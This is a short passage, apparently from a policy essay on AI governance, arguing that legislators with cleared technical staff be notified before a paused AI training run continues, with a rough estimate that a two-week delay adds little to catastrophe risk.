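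Legislators would therefore have to be notified before the run continues, and they would need technical staff with clearances. Officials will object that this wastes time and risks a leak. The risk of a leak is real, but a short delay adds little to the risk of catastrophe. If the rival's chance of finishing first rises steadily to 25% over six months, stopping the example run for two weeks raises that chance by about two percentage points. Even if nobody did safety work in those two weeks, the total risk of catastrophe would rise only from 2% to about 2.04%.
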